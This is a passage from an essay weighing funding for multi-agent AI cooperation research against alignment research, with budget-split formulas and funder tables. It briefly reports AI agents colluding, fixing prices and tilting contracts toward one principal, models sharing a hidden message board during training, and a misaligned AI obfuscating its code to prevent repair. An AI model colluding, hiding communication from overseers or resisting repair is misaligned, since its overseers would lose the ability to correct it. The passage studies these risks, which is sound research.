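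The participant who imagined a Flash War between loyal AI systems raised a different problem. Before leaders trust an AI to negotiate for them, they have to judge whether it negotiates well. They may be able to judge this only if researchers have already developed simulations that test negotiating skill, tools for examining how one AI reasons about another, and norms for settling conflicts. Even if a capable AI can forecast its own failures accurately, as Shulman expected, leaders can't tell an accurate forecast from a merely confident one unless the AI has a record in similar situations, which somebody has to create.

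Critch called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI, because people would lose the ability to check whether the answers were reasonable. This concern applies less to mathematics, since a computer can check a proof however strange the system that wrote it. But a computer can't check whether the five schools that share an assistant have agreed on fair weights. It therefore seems fairly safe to leave the mathematics to future AI, while people still need to work out what they want from an agreement.

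The AI that does the research also works for somebody. An AI that served company A might tilt the contract between the two boards in A's favour, as the Rust agent tilted the contest in Anthropic's turf war experiment. Company B would therefore need its own experts, human or AI, to read the draft.

AI can also help with alignment research, so that work could be deferred too. But while people could rely on an aligned system for much of the work on cooperation, they can't safely rely on a misaligned one to explain how to align it. If there is time to do the two in order, this is a good reason to put alignment first.

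### Four directions for many principals

Critch and Krueger used the last four of their 29 research directions to sketch what early multi/multi research might look like, and described how each could go wrong.

**Capacity oversight criteria** would specify what a developer needs in order to build a system that could outcompete humanity as a whole. Regulators could then separate computing projects that are obviously safe from those that need precautions or outside oversight, and forbid some altogether. Many American farming rules similarly apply only above a certain level of production or fuel storage. Building many dangerous systems to find the thresholds would defeat the purpose, so Critch and Krueger suggest measuring how much extra processing speed or memory lets one system dominate another in games, and developing a theory from the results. These experiments might produce systems that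 are good at dominating others. Malicious groups could also use published thresholds to learn what to buy, and everyone else might be encouraged to stay just below the limit.

Of the four directions, this one seems to have come closest to policy. Amodei's proposal uses thresholds, but they are based on what a model can do, not on its developer's resources. Resources have the advantage that an inspector can check them before training starts. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the industry. In discussing multi/multi comprehension, Critch and Krueger asked how one party can understand another's AI system while respecting the owner's privacy, and such evaluators could help with that.

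**Social contract learning** would teach AI systems to respect norms that protect people other than their principals. Critch and Krueger illustrate it with Alice, who works for Alphacorp, and Bob, who works for Betacorp. On a date, Alice offers to have her company buy Betacorp's widgets at an exorbitant price. Betacorp's shareholders would gain, but Bob may well refuse because Alice would be betraying her employer. An AI that cared only about Betacorp would accept. The sellers that fixed prices in Anthropic's pricing game showed no such restraint either. Critch and Krueger proposed starting with self-driving cars, since each car must protect its passenger, respect other drivers and avoid adding to traffic jams. They warned that a solution that worked for cars might fail if companies applied it elsewhere too soon.

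**Reimplementation security** would stop one party from modifying its AI system in ways that endanger others. Proposed methods include scrambling a program's code so that outsiders can run it but not understand it, and restricting access to hardware that could be used to reverse-engineer it. Anthropic's delay shows that companies now spend time on protecting their weights, though they also have commercial reasons to do so. A misaligned AI could use the same techniques to prevent people from repairing it. Scrambled code would also hinder agreements between AI systems that rely on reading each other's programs.

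**Human-compatible equilibria** are arrangements in which nobody gains by replacing a person with a machine. In Critch and Krueger's example, a business owner who writes her own blog falls behind in search rankings, so she hands over the layout to a specialist firm, then the headlines, and finally the writing. A person may lose a role because they are slower or make worse decisions, or because nobody can inspect their mind.

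To illustrate that last handicap with invented numbers, suppose a company gains 10 from an honest trade and loses 20 when its partner cheats. A human partner who cheats one time in ten is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 per trade. An AI that can prove it cheats only one time in a hundred is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. The company will choose the AI unless the person offers at least 2.7 more per trade.

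Critch and Krueger suggested modelling a person's decisions as a program that AI systems could examine to predict when the person would cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem about conditional disclosure also concerns transparent agents, but it assumes agents that can bind themselves in ways people can't. The human side of the problem seems much less developed.

### When better cooperation makes things worse

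Critch scored multi-agent reinforcement learning so low partly because machines could cooperate very well and still trade only with each other. He thought the most useful projects teach separately trained agents to cooperate while they compete, because this could prevent conflicts that harm bystanders. But he warned that even these projects could help machines collude, or gradually push people out because machines cooperate better and faster.

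Developers may not notice when it happens. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months during training, and that the company discovered this only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

The formula for expected loss shows how much harm of this kind cooperation research could do before it stopped being worthwhile. In the earlier example, with a 20 per cent chance of alignment failure and a 10 per cent chance of cooperation failure, the expected loss was 0.28. Suppose research on cooperation halves the second chance to 5 per cent but also helps misaligned systems work together, which raises the first. The expected loss stays at 0.28 if

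*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.05 = 0.28

which gives *p* ≈ 0.242. The research therefore does more harm than good if it raises the chance of alignment failure by more than about 4 percentage points.

Christiano compared cooperation with other general improvements, such as bigger brains or more accurate beliefs. All of them help people solve problems but also make new problems arrive sooner. He guessed that better cooperation offered a better tradeoff than bigger brains but a worse one than more accurate beliefs. Critch agreed, but thought some ways of improving beliefs could make people less willing to cooperate, because expecting betrayal can cause it.

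These risks seem a better reason to choose projects carefully within a field than to avoid the field. Critch and Krueger discussed possible side effects of all their research directions, including the 12 single/single ones, and remarked that excluding everything with a possible bad effect would have left their report empty. A tool that lets outsiders see what two companies' agents have agreed to is less likely to backfire than a training method that makes the agents better at agreeing.

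### Research that makes regulation possible

Critch valued technical research mainly for its effect on later rules, since lawmakers rarely demand what seems technically impossible. He used the term "governance demand" for public and political pressure on AI companies, such as demands for fairness or for the survival of humanity. A company can easily call a demand unreasonable when the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away, but this is harder when they already exist, especially if a competitor has adopted them. Critch therefore wanted computer scientists to predict what society would demand over the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions, without exaggerating how complete those solutions were.

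Amodei's latest essay makes such demands, proposing laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. Testers already have many ways of examining one company's models. None of the five principles is specifically about how different companies' agents behave together, although a testing requirement could cover it. Lawmakers would find it hard to require such a test today, because only two or three of 40 benchmarks resemble one. By Critch's argument, a researcher who built a good test would also make it possible for lawmakers to require it.

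Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, objected that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective. Established companies may, for example, shape the rules to be lenient on themselves and strict on newcomers. Critch, who had praised the European Union's data protection law, replied that its main value was in getting governments to start deciding what companies' systems may do with information about people. He agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. The objection is still relevant when the head of a leading AI company proposes the rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of this kind.

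The argument also supports research outside the multi/multi field. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that most demands will be vague, such as that AI shouldn't deceive people into thinking it is human. To satisfy one, developers must work out which behaviour it covers, train the system accordingly and make sure that it still behaves that way in new situations. Preference learning and robustness research provide methods for this. Critch gave both fields a 1 for helpfulness, but by his own standard they probably deserve more.

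### How researchers rank the fields

The 2025 survey of 272 experts ranked dangers rather than research areas, and a danger can be serious even if one more researcher could do little about it. Most of the explicit rankings from the 2020 and 2021 debates are individuals' judgements, of which Critch's scores are the most detailed. Christiano thought the most valuable work besides alignment was improving institutions directly and making AI better at the tasks that help guide society, but he didn't consider computer scientists the best people to improve institutions. Critch thought Christiano underestimated what technical work could do for cooperation among people, and gave the modest example of smart contracts, which are agreements that a computer program carries out automatically.

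They disagreed much less about multi-agent reinforcement learning. Critch scored it low, Christiano wouldn't have put it near the top of his list, and Shulman doubted that it was particularly helpful. So both sides would be disappointed if a newcomer chose the field because it sounds like the opposite of single/single research. They disagreed more about computational social choice. Critch scored it highly, but Christiano wouldn't have put it near the top of his list either.

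Critch also scored how much a researcher learns about existential safety from working in each field. Agent foundations scored highest, at 8, and accountability lowest, at 3, although he thought accountability was far more helpful. The best field for a new researcher may therefore differ from the best field for long-term work.

Shah's best guess in 2021 was that, other things being equal, one more technical researcher would do more good in alignment than in coordination. But he thought the person's relative interest in the two subjects usually mattered much more, and Critch emphatically agreed.

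## How should research money and people be divided?

Shah and Critch agreed that a researcher's own interest usually matters more than the choice between the two fields. Funders can't rely on such interest, because every budget ends up split somehow, even if nobody has thought about the split. One way to choose the split is to keep moving money to wherever the next dollar would do the most good, until moving it no longer helps.

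### A rule for splitting a budget

The rule needs three numbers for each field:

- *w* is the share of the expected loss that comes from the failures the field studies.
- *t* is the field's tractability, measured here as the fraction of that loss that each doubling of its budget would remove.
- *x* is its share of spending.

The rule also needs an assumption about how quickly returns fall as a field grows. A common one is that benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, so that going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million. Nobody has tested this for AI safety, but it is what we would expect if researchers do the most promising projects first. The good done by a field's next dollar is then proportional to

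*w* × *t* / *x*

Moving a dollar from one field to another helps as long as this number is higher in the field that receives it. The best split makes the number equal in every field, so each field's share of the money should be proportional to *w* × *t*. A field should get twice as much money if it deals with twice as much expected loss or is twice as tractable.

As an illustration, suppose multi/multi failures account for 20 per cent of the expected loss, multi/multi research gets 5 per cent of the money, and single/single research accounts for the rest of both. If the two are equally tractable, we can set *t* to 1 and leave it out:

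- multi/multi: 0.20 / 0.05 = 4
- single/single: 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84

The next dollar does about 4.75 times as much good in multi/multi research as in single/single research. The ratio falls to 2.25 when multi/multi research's share of the money reaches 10 per cent, and the advantage disappears at 20 per cent.

Now suppose multi/multi research is only a fifth as tractable as single/single research, perhaps because theorems about bargaining agents do little to change how companies behave. Then *w* × *t* is 0.04 for multi/multi and 0.80 for single/single, so the best share for multi/multi is 0.04/0.84, or 4.8 per cent. The current 5 per cent would be about right even though multi/multi failures cause a fifth of the loss, so a small share of spending is not by itself evidence of a mistake.

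The rule also shows how much a bad split costs. With equal tractability, moving from 5 to 20 per cent adds

0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.14

to the total benefit. Since e^0.14 ≈ 1.15, a funder could get the same improvement by keeping the old split and raising the whole budget by 15 per cent. The table gives this cost for a funder who isn't sure whether the best share is 5 or 20 per cent.

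| | Spend 5% on multi/multi | Spend 10% | Spend 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best share is really 5%** | 0% | 1.7% | 10% |
| **Best share is really 20%** | 15% | 4.5% | 0% |

Doubling the share to 10 per cent wastes very little if the sceptics are right and recovers about two thirds of the loss if they are wrong. A funder who thought both cases equally likely would do best with a share of around 12.5 per cent.

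### What the spending figures imply

The 5 per cent in the example came from comparing the 2026 joint funding call with the wiki estimate of all spending on technical safety research. That estimate now looks much too low. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and bringing new people into the field, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the grant-making platform Manifund. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder.

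Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) offers the nearest thing to a headcount, estimating that 20 to 25 full-time staff work on theory and tools for "aligning multiple AIs". A wider group of agendas, which includes work on whose values an AI should follow, has 40 to 65. More than 500 people work on what the review calls iterative alignment, which means training a model on judgements of its output. These are rough guesses, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. Seven of the nine people they name under tools also appear under theory, so the estimate of 20 to 25 may count some work twice.

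With *t* as the tractability of multi/multi research relative to single/single, the next dollar does

*t* × [*w*/(1 − *w*)] ÷ [*x*/(1 − *x*)]

times as much good in multi/multi. The table keeps the assumption that *w* is 20 per cent and replaces the invented spending share with real figures.

| Nearest figure for multi/multi | Compared with | Share | Advantage of the next dollar or person if equally tractable | Relative tractability at which the current share is right |
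|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint call, about $5 million a year | Coefficient's $351 million | 1.4% | 18 times | 6% |
| Joint call and ARIA's Scaling Trust, about $21 million a year | Coefficient's $351 million | 5.6% | 4 times | 24% |
| 20–25 staff on theory and tools | 500 on iterative alignment | 4–5% | 5–6 times | 16–20% |
| 40–65 staff on all multi-agent agendas | 500 on iterative alignment | 7–12% | 2–3 times | 32–52% |

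Most of the errors in these figures make multi/multi research's share look larger than it is. Arb Research doesn't sort agendas by number of principals, so its multi-agent staff include people who study one company's team of agents. The 500 leaves out interpretability and the testing of dangerous abilities, and the $351 million leaves out other funders and everything companies spend. Coefficient also pays for some of the multi-agent tools, which makes the share look smaller than it is, but the amounts aren't public. The true share is probably no more than about 5 per cent.

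If cooperation failures cause a fifth of the loss, today's split is right only if extra multi/multi work is at most about a fifth as tractable as extra alignment work. If they cause only 5 per cent of the loss, the split is about right if both kinds of work are equally tractable.

### When safety needs both fields to succeed

A good outcome requires success in both kinds of research, which the rule treats as separate. Bargaining tools for loyal AI systems, for example, are of little use if the systems aren't loyal. If *p* is again the chance of alignment failure and *q* is the chance of cooperation failure among aligned systems, the probability of a good outcome is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Lowering *q* by one percentage point therefore raises that probability by only (1 − *p*) percentage points, which is 0.8 points if *p* is 20 per cent and 0.1 points if *p* is 90 per cent.

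Lowering *p* by one point is likewise worth only (1 − *q*) points, so the loss shares from the earlier formula slightly overstate the value of alignment research.

Suppose the next doubling of either field's budget would remove a tenth of that field's own failure probability, and *q* is 30 per cent. The best share for multi/multi research is then roughly *q*(1 − *p*) divided by the sum of *q*(1 − *p*) and *p*(1 − *q*):

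| Chance of alignment failure (*p*) | Best share for multi/multi |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 90% | 5% |

Someone who thinks alignment will almost certainly fail should put nearly everything into alignment, even if they also expect cooperation to fail often. The employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who doubt that anyone can safely release their companies' strongest models have this reason to favour alignment research. But if their work lowered *p* from 60 to 30 per cent, the best share for multi/multi research would more than double, and funders would need researchers in that field who were ready to use the money.

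### Thresholds, shared work, timing and fit

Some projects have no value until they are fully funded, so they don't fit a logarithmic curve, which implies that the first dollar in an empty field is enormously valuable. Suppose a realistic test of how rival companies' agents behave together costs $3 million to build. The joint call pays at most $1 million per project, so three grants to three separate teams might produce three unfinished tests. Each grant is worth nothing until someone commits the other $2 million, and then it is worth a great deal. Funders should pay for such projects in full or not at all.

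Some work, such as interpretability, belongs to both fields. With the money split 5 to 95, a shared project that is 70 per cent as effective as a specialised project in each field would do 0.7 × (4 + 0.84) ≈ 3.4 units of good per dollar, compared with 4 for pure multi/multi work and 0.84 for pure alignment work. At the best split of 20 to 80, each kind of specialised work would do 1 unit and the shared project 1.4. Shared projects are therefore a good choice at either split, and the best choice once the split is nearly right. They also suit a funder who is unsure of *w*. On similar grounds, Critch recommended applying insights from agent foundations to interpretability, fairness and accountability rather than to making AI more capable.

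The rule also covers only how to divide resources at a single moment. Kosoy and Shulman expected aligned AI to do much of the research on cooperation later, which would make it sensible to spend less on that research now. A funder can save money for later, but experienced researchers take time to train. A group of 25 people takes about six years to reach 125 if it grows by 30 per cent a year, and more than two years if it doubles every year. It therefore makes more sense to postpone work on theorems than to postpone training people to judge negotiating agents.

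The choice of field should also depend on how productive each researcher would be in it. In the first example, multi/multi work has an advantage of only 4.75, so a researcher who would be six times as productive in alignment should choose alignment. A sixfold difference in one person's output between two subjects is quite plausible, especially if they find one of them dull. When multi/multi research is a fifth as tractable, its advantage disappears, and researchers should choose whichever field suits them better.

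### Newcomers or converts?

A simple calculation supports Critch's advice to steer newcomers, rather than existing alignment researchers, towards multi/multi research. Suppose there are 500 alignment researchers and 25 multi/multi researchers, which is close to Arb Research's figures, and that the best share for multi/multi research is 20 per cent. Reaching that share by moving existing researchers would require 80 people to leave subjects they know. If all newcomers went into multi/multi research, 100 would be enough, because 125 is 20 per cent of 625. If only half did, it would take about 270.

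Those newcomers could in principle come from other teams at AI companies. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of five large AI companies. The total number of safety researchers is therefore worth changing as well as the split. In the first example, fixing the split was worth as much as a 15 per cent larger budget. If returns to staff work in the same way, a company with 5 per cent of its people in safety could match that gain by moving fewer than one in a hundred of its employees into safety research.

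Critch complained that alignment researchers took him to be telling people not to work on alignment. He wrote that he was pushing against a situation in which almost everyone who worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation. He wondered whether he should encourage people to do both, so that newcomers had more ways to contribute. Christiano replied that some of what Critch had written was very close to advice against alignment work. He said he would care much less if Critch told established researchers to leave alignment than if Critch told students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, not to enter it. Christiano added that he considered alignment one of the best ways to deal with misaligned AI, but not the most important thing to work on.

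Shah kept arguing for alignment because he disagreed with Critch about an important subject that many people would read about. After many conversations, he wrote that Critch had convinced him that knowing which field was better on the margin wasn't very important. That is reasonable advice for one person choosing a career, but it is less useful to a foundation, whose choices affect hundreds of careers at once and can't all be based on personal fit.

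### What each recommendation assumes

None of the participants in the 2021 debate gave an estimate of tractability. The last column gives the relative tractability that, under the rule, they would have to believe in for 5 per cent to be the right share for multi/multi research.

| View | Share of loss from outside alignment failure | Best share if equally tractable | Tractability that would justify 5% |
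|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | more than 50% | more than 50% | below 5% |
| Shulman | at most 33% | at most 33% | 11%, if the share of loss is 33% |
| Christiano, counting only deaths | 29% | 29% | 13% |

The shares of loss come from the estimates discussed earlier, and they overstate how much of the loss multi/multi research addresses, because some of the harm outside alignment failure is terrorism or misuse. Still, Christiano's own figures would justify giving cooperation research a much larger share of money and people if he thought it was as tractable as alignment research. But he was sceptical of most of the technical work on coordination that Critch favoured, and Shulman expected aligned AI to do that work. Their case for putting alignment first therefore depends at least as much on what cooperation research can achieve as on how much of the danger it addresses.

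Shah did not estimate the loss. His best guess is that one more technical researcher does more good in alignment. If cooperation failures cause a fifth of the loss and get a twentieth of the effort, this implies that cooperation work is less than about 21 per cent as tractable as alignment work. If they cause only a twentieth of the loss and get the same share of the effort, it implies only that cooperation work is less tractable than alignment work.

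Critch's advice required only modest tractability, because he attributed so much of the loss to causes other than misalignment. In his November 2020 post, he also compared alignment research with earlier work on AI capabilities. Most capabilities researchers saw their work as a step towards safe and useful products, yet the field paid too little attention to its effects on society until people began to work on safety and ethics directly. He expected the same to happen if alignment researchers treated single/single work as a step towards multi/multi and nobody worked on multi/multi directly. In 2021 he predicted that researchers concerned with extinction would neglect multi/multi delegation for at least another three to five years, and the staffing figures for 2025 fit that forecast.

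Großmann still considers alignment an important way to control risk, but he would add a third field, the resilience of institutions. For example, AI makes it easy to send a public office hundreds of applications or legal filings, and he wants developers and the affected offices to respond together when that happens. He also proposes monitoring AI's effects on society continuously, rather than certifying a system once, and keeping the people who deploy agents identifiable and accountable.

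Resilience of this kind limits damage from both kinds of failure, so its *w* is close to 100 per cent, but each doubling of spending may remove only a little of the loss. The table uses invented numbers. It first treats resilience as a quarter as tractable as the other fields, then halves the tractability of alignment to reflect Großmann's doubts.

| | Alignment | Multi/multi | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
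| Share of loss addressed | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Best share, alignment fully tractable | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Best share, alignment half as tractable | 47% | 24% | 29% |

Alignment gets the largest share here even under strong doubts about it. The case for resilience is also weaker if most of the expected loss comes from extinction. Nobody can recover from extinction, so in that case resilience would have to help by stopping small failures from growing.

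The group that met in Singapore in 2026 moved closer to Großmann's position. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who wrote up its research priorities, added societal resilience as a fourth area beside risk assessment, development and control, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown gaps in prevention. They don't assign amounts to the four areas. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Under the rule, weak incentives make all technical research less tractable, because a method that nobody adopts doesn't reduce the loss.

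Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned a quick survey of 34 areas of AI safety to find out where the next dollar or employee would reduce risk most. Michael Dickens, who wrote it, concluded that communication and advocacy for putting specific policies into practice were neglected. This is an argument for funding work other than research. Getting one good law passed could make technical research more valuable, whether it deals with one principal or many.

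### What funders say they will pay for

A few foundations decide most of the split. The six largest in Manifund's digest expect to give about $1.7 billion in 2026, although Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Stated priorities that bear on the split |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | catastrophic risks, with grants mostly found through its own research; a call for founders of new AI safety organisations |
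| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | resilience to biological and cyber threats, safety of AI models, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | advice to large donors; a fund for frontier AI |
| Macroscopic | up to $100 million | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between advanced AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | about $100 million | safety research capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China; AI governance in Europe |
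| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | limits on AI such as data-centre certification, speed limits, liability laws and off-switches |

Of the six funders, only Macroscopic names cooperation between AI systems as a priority. If it spent a third of its money on that, the amount would be about $33 million, or 2 per cent of their total. The OpenAI Foundation's programme is closer to resilience in Großmann's sense, except for its work on model safety, which sounds like single/single research.

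Several of the others address cooperation failure without funding research on AI systems that cooperate. Astralis pays for cooperation between countries. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits and liability laws, which could change the game between competing companies as the fine does in the two-board example. Counting this money would raise the share spent on cooperation problems well above 5 per cent. This spending would fit Christiano's view that institutions deserve more than technical work on coordination does, but it leaves open who will build the tests and inspection tools such laws would need.

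The Survival and Flourishing Fund is also directly funding agreements between rivals. Critch sits on the two-person board of the company that runs its grant process. The fund has announced a $5–20 million prize for starting inspections in which leading AI companies help examine each other under independent supervision. Before a model's release, the inspections would look for security risks, such as the model escaping from its test environment. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other funders add twice as much. A prize suits work that has to reach a threshold, because the fund pays only once inspections start.

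Multi/multi research may be limited more by a shortage of suitable people than by money. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, 5 per cent of the six funders' $1.7 billion would pay for about 340 people, and 20 per cent would pay for about 1,400. Arb Research counted 20 to 25 people working on theory and tools for multiple AI systems. A funder who tried to reach 20 per cent quickly would run out of suitable people long before running out of money, and would probably fund weak projects or relabelled multi-agent engineering. At first, the funder could spend the money better on fellowships, university posts, and the few large projects that no single grant can cover.
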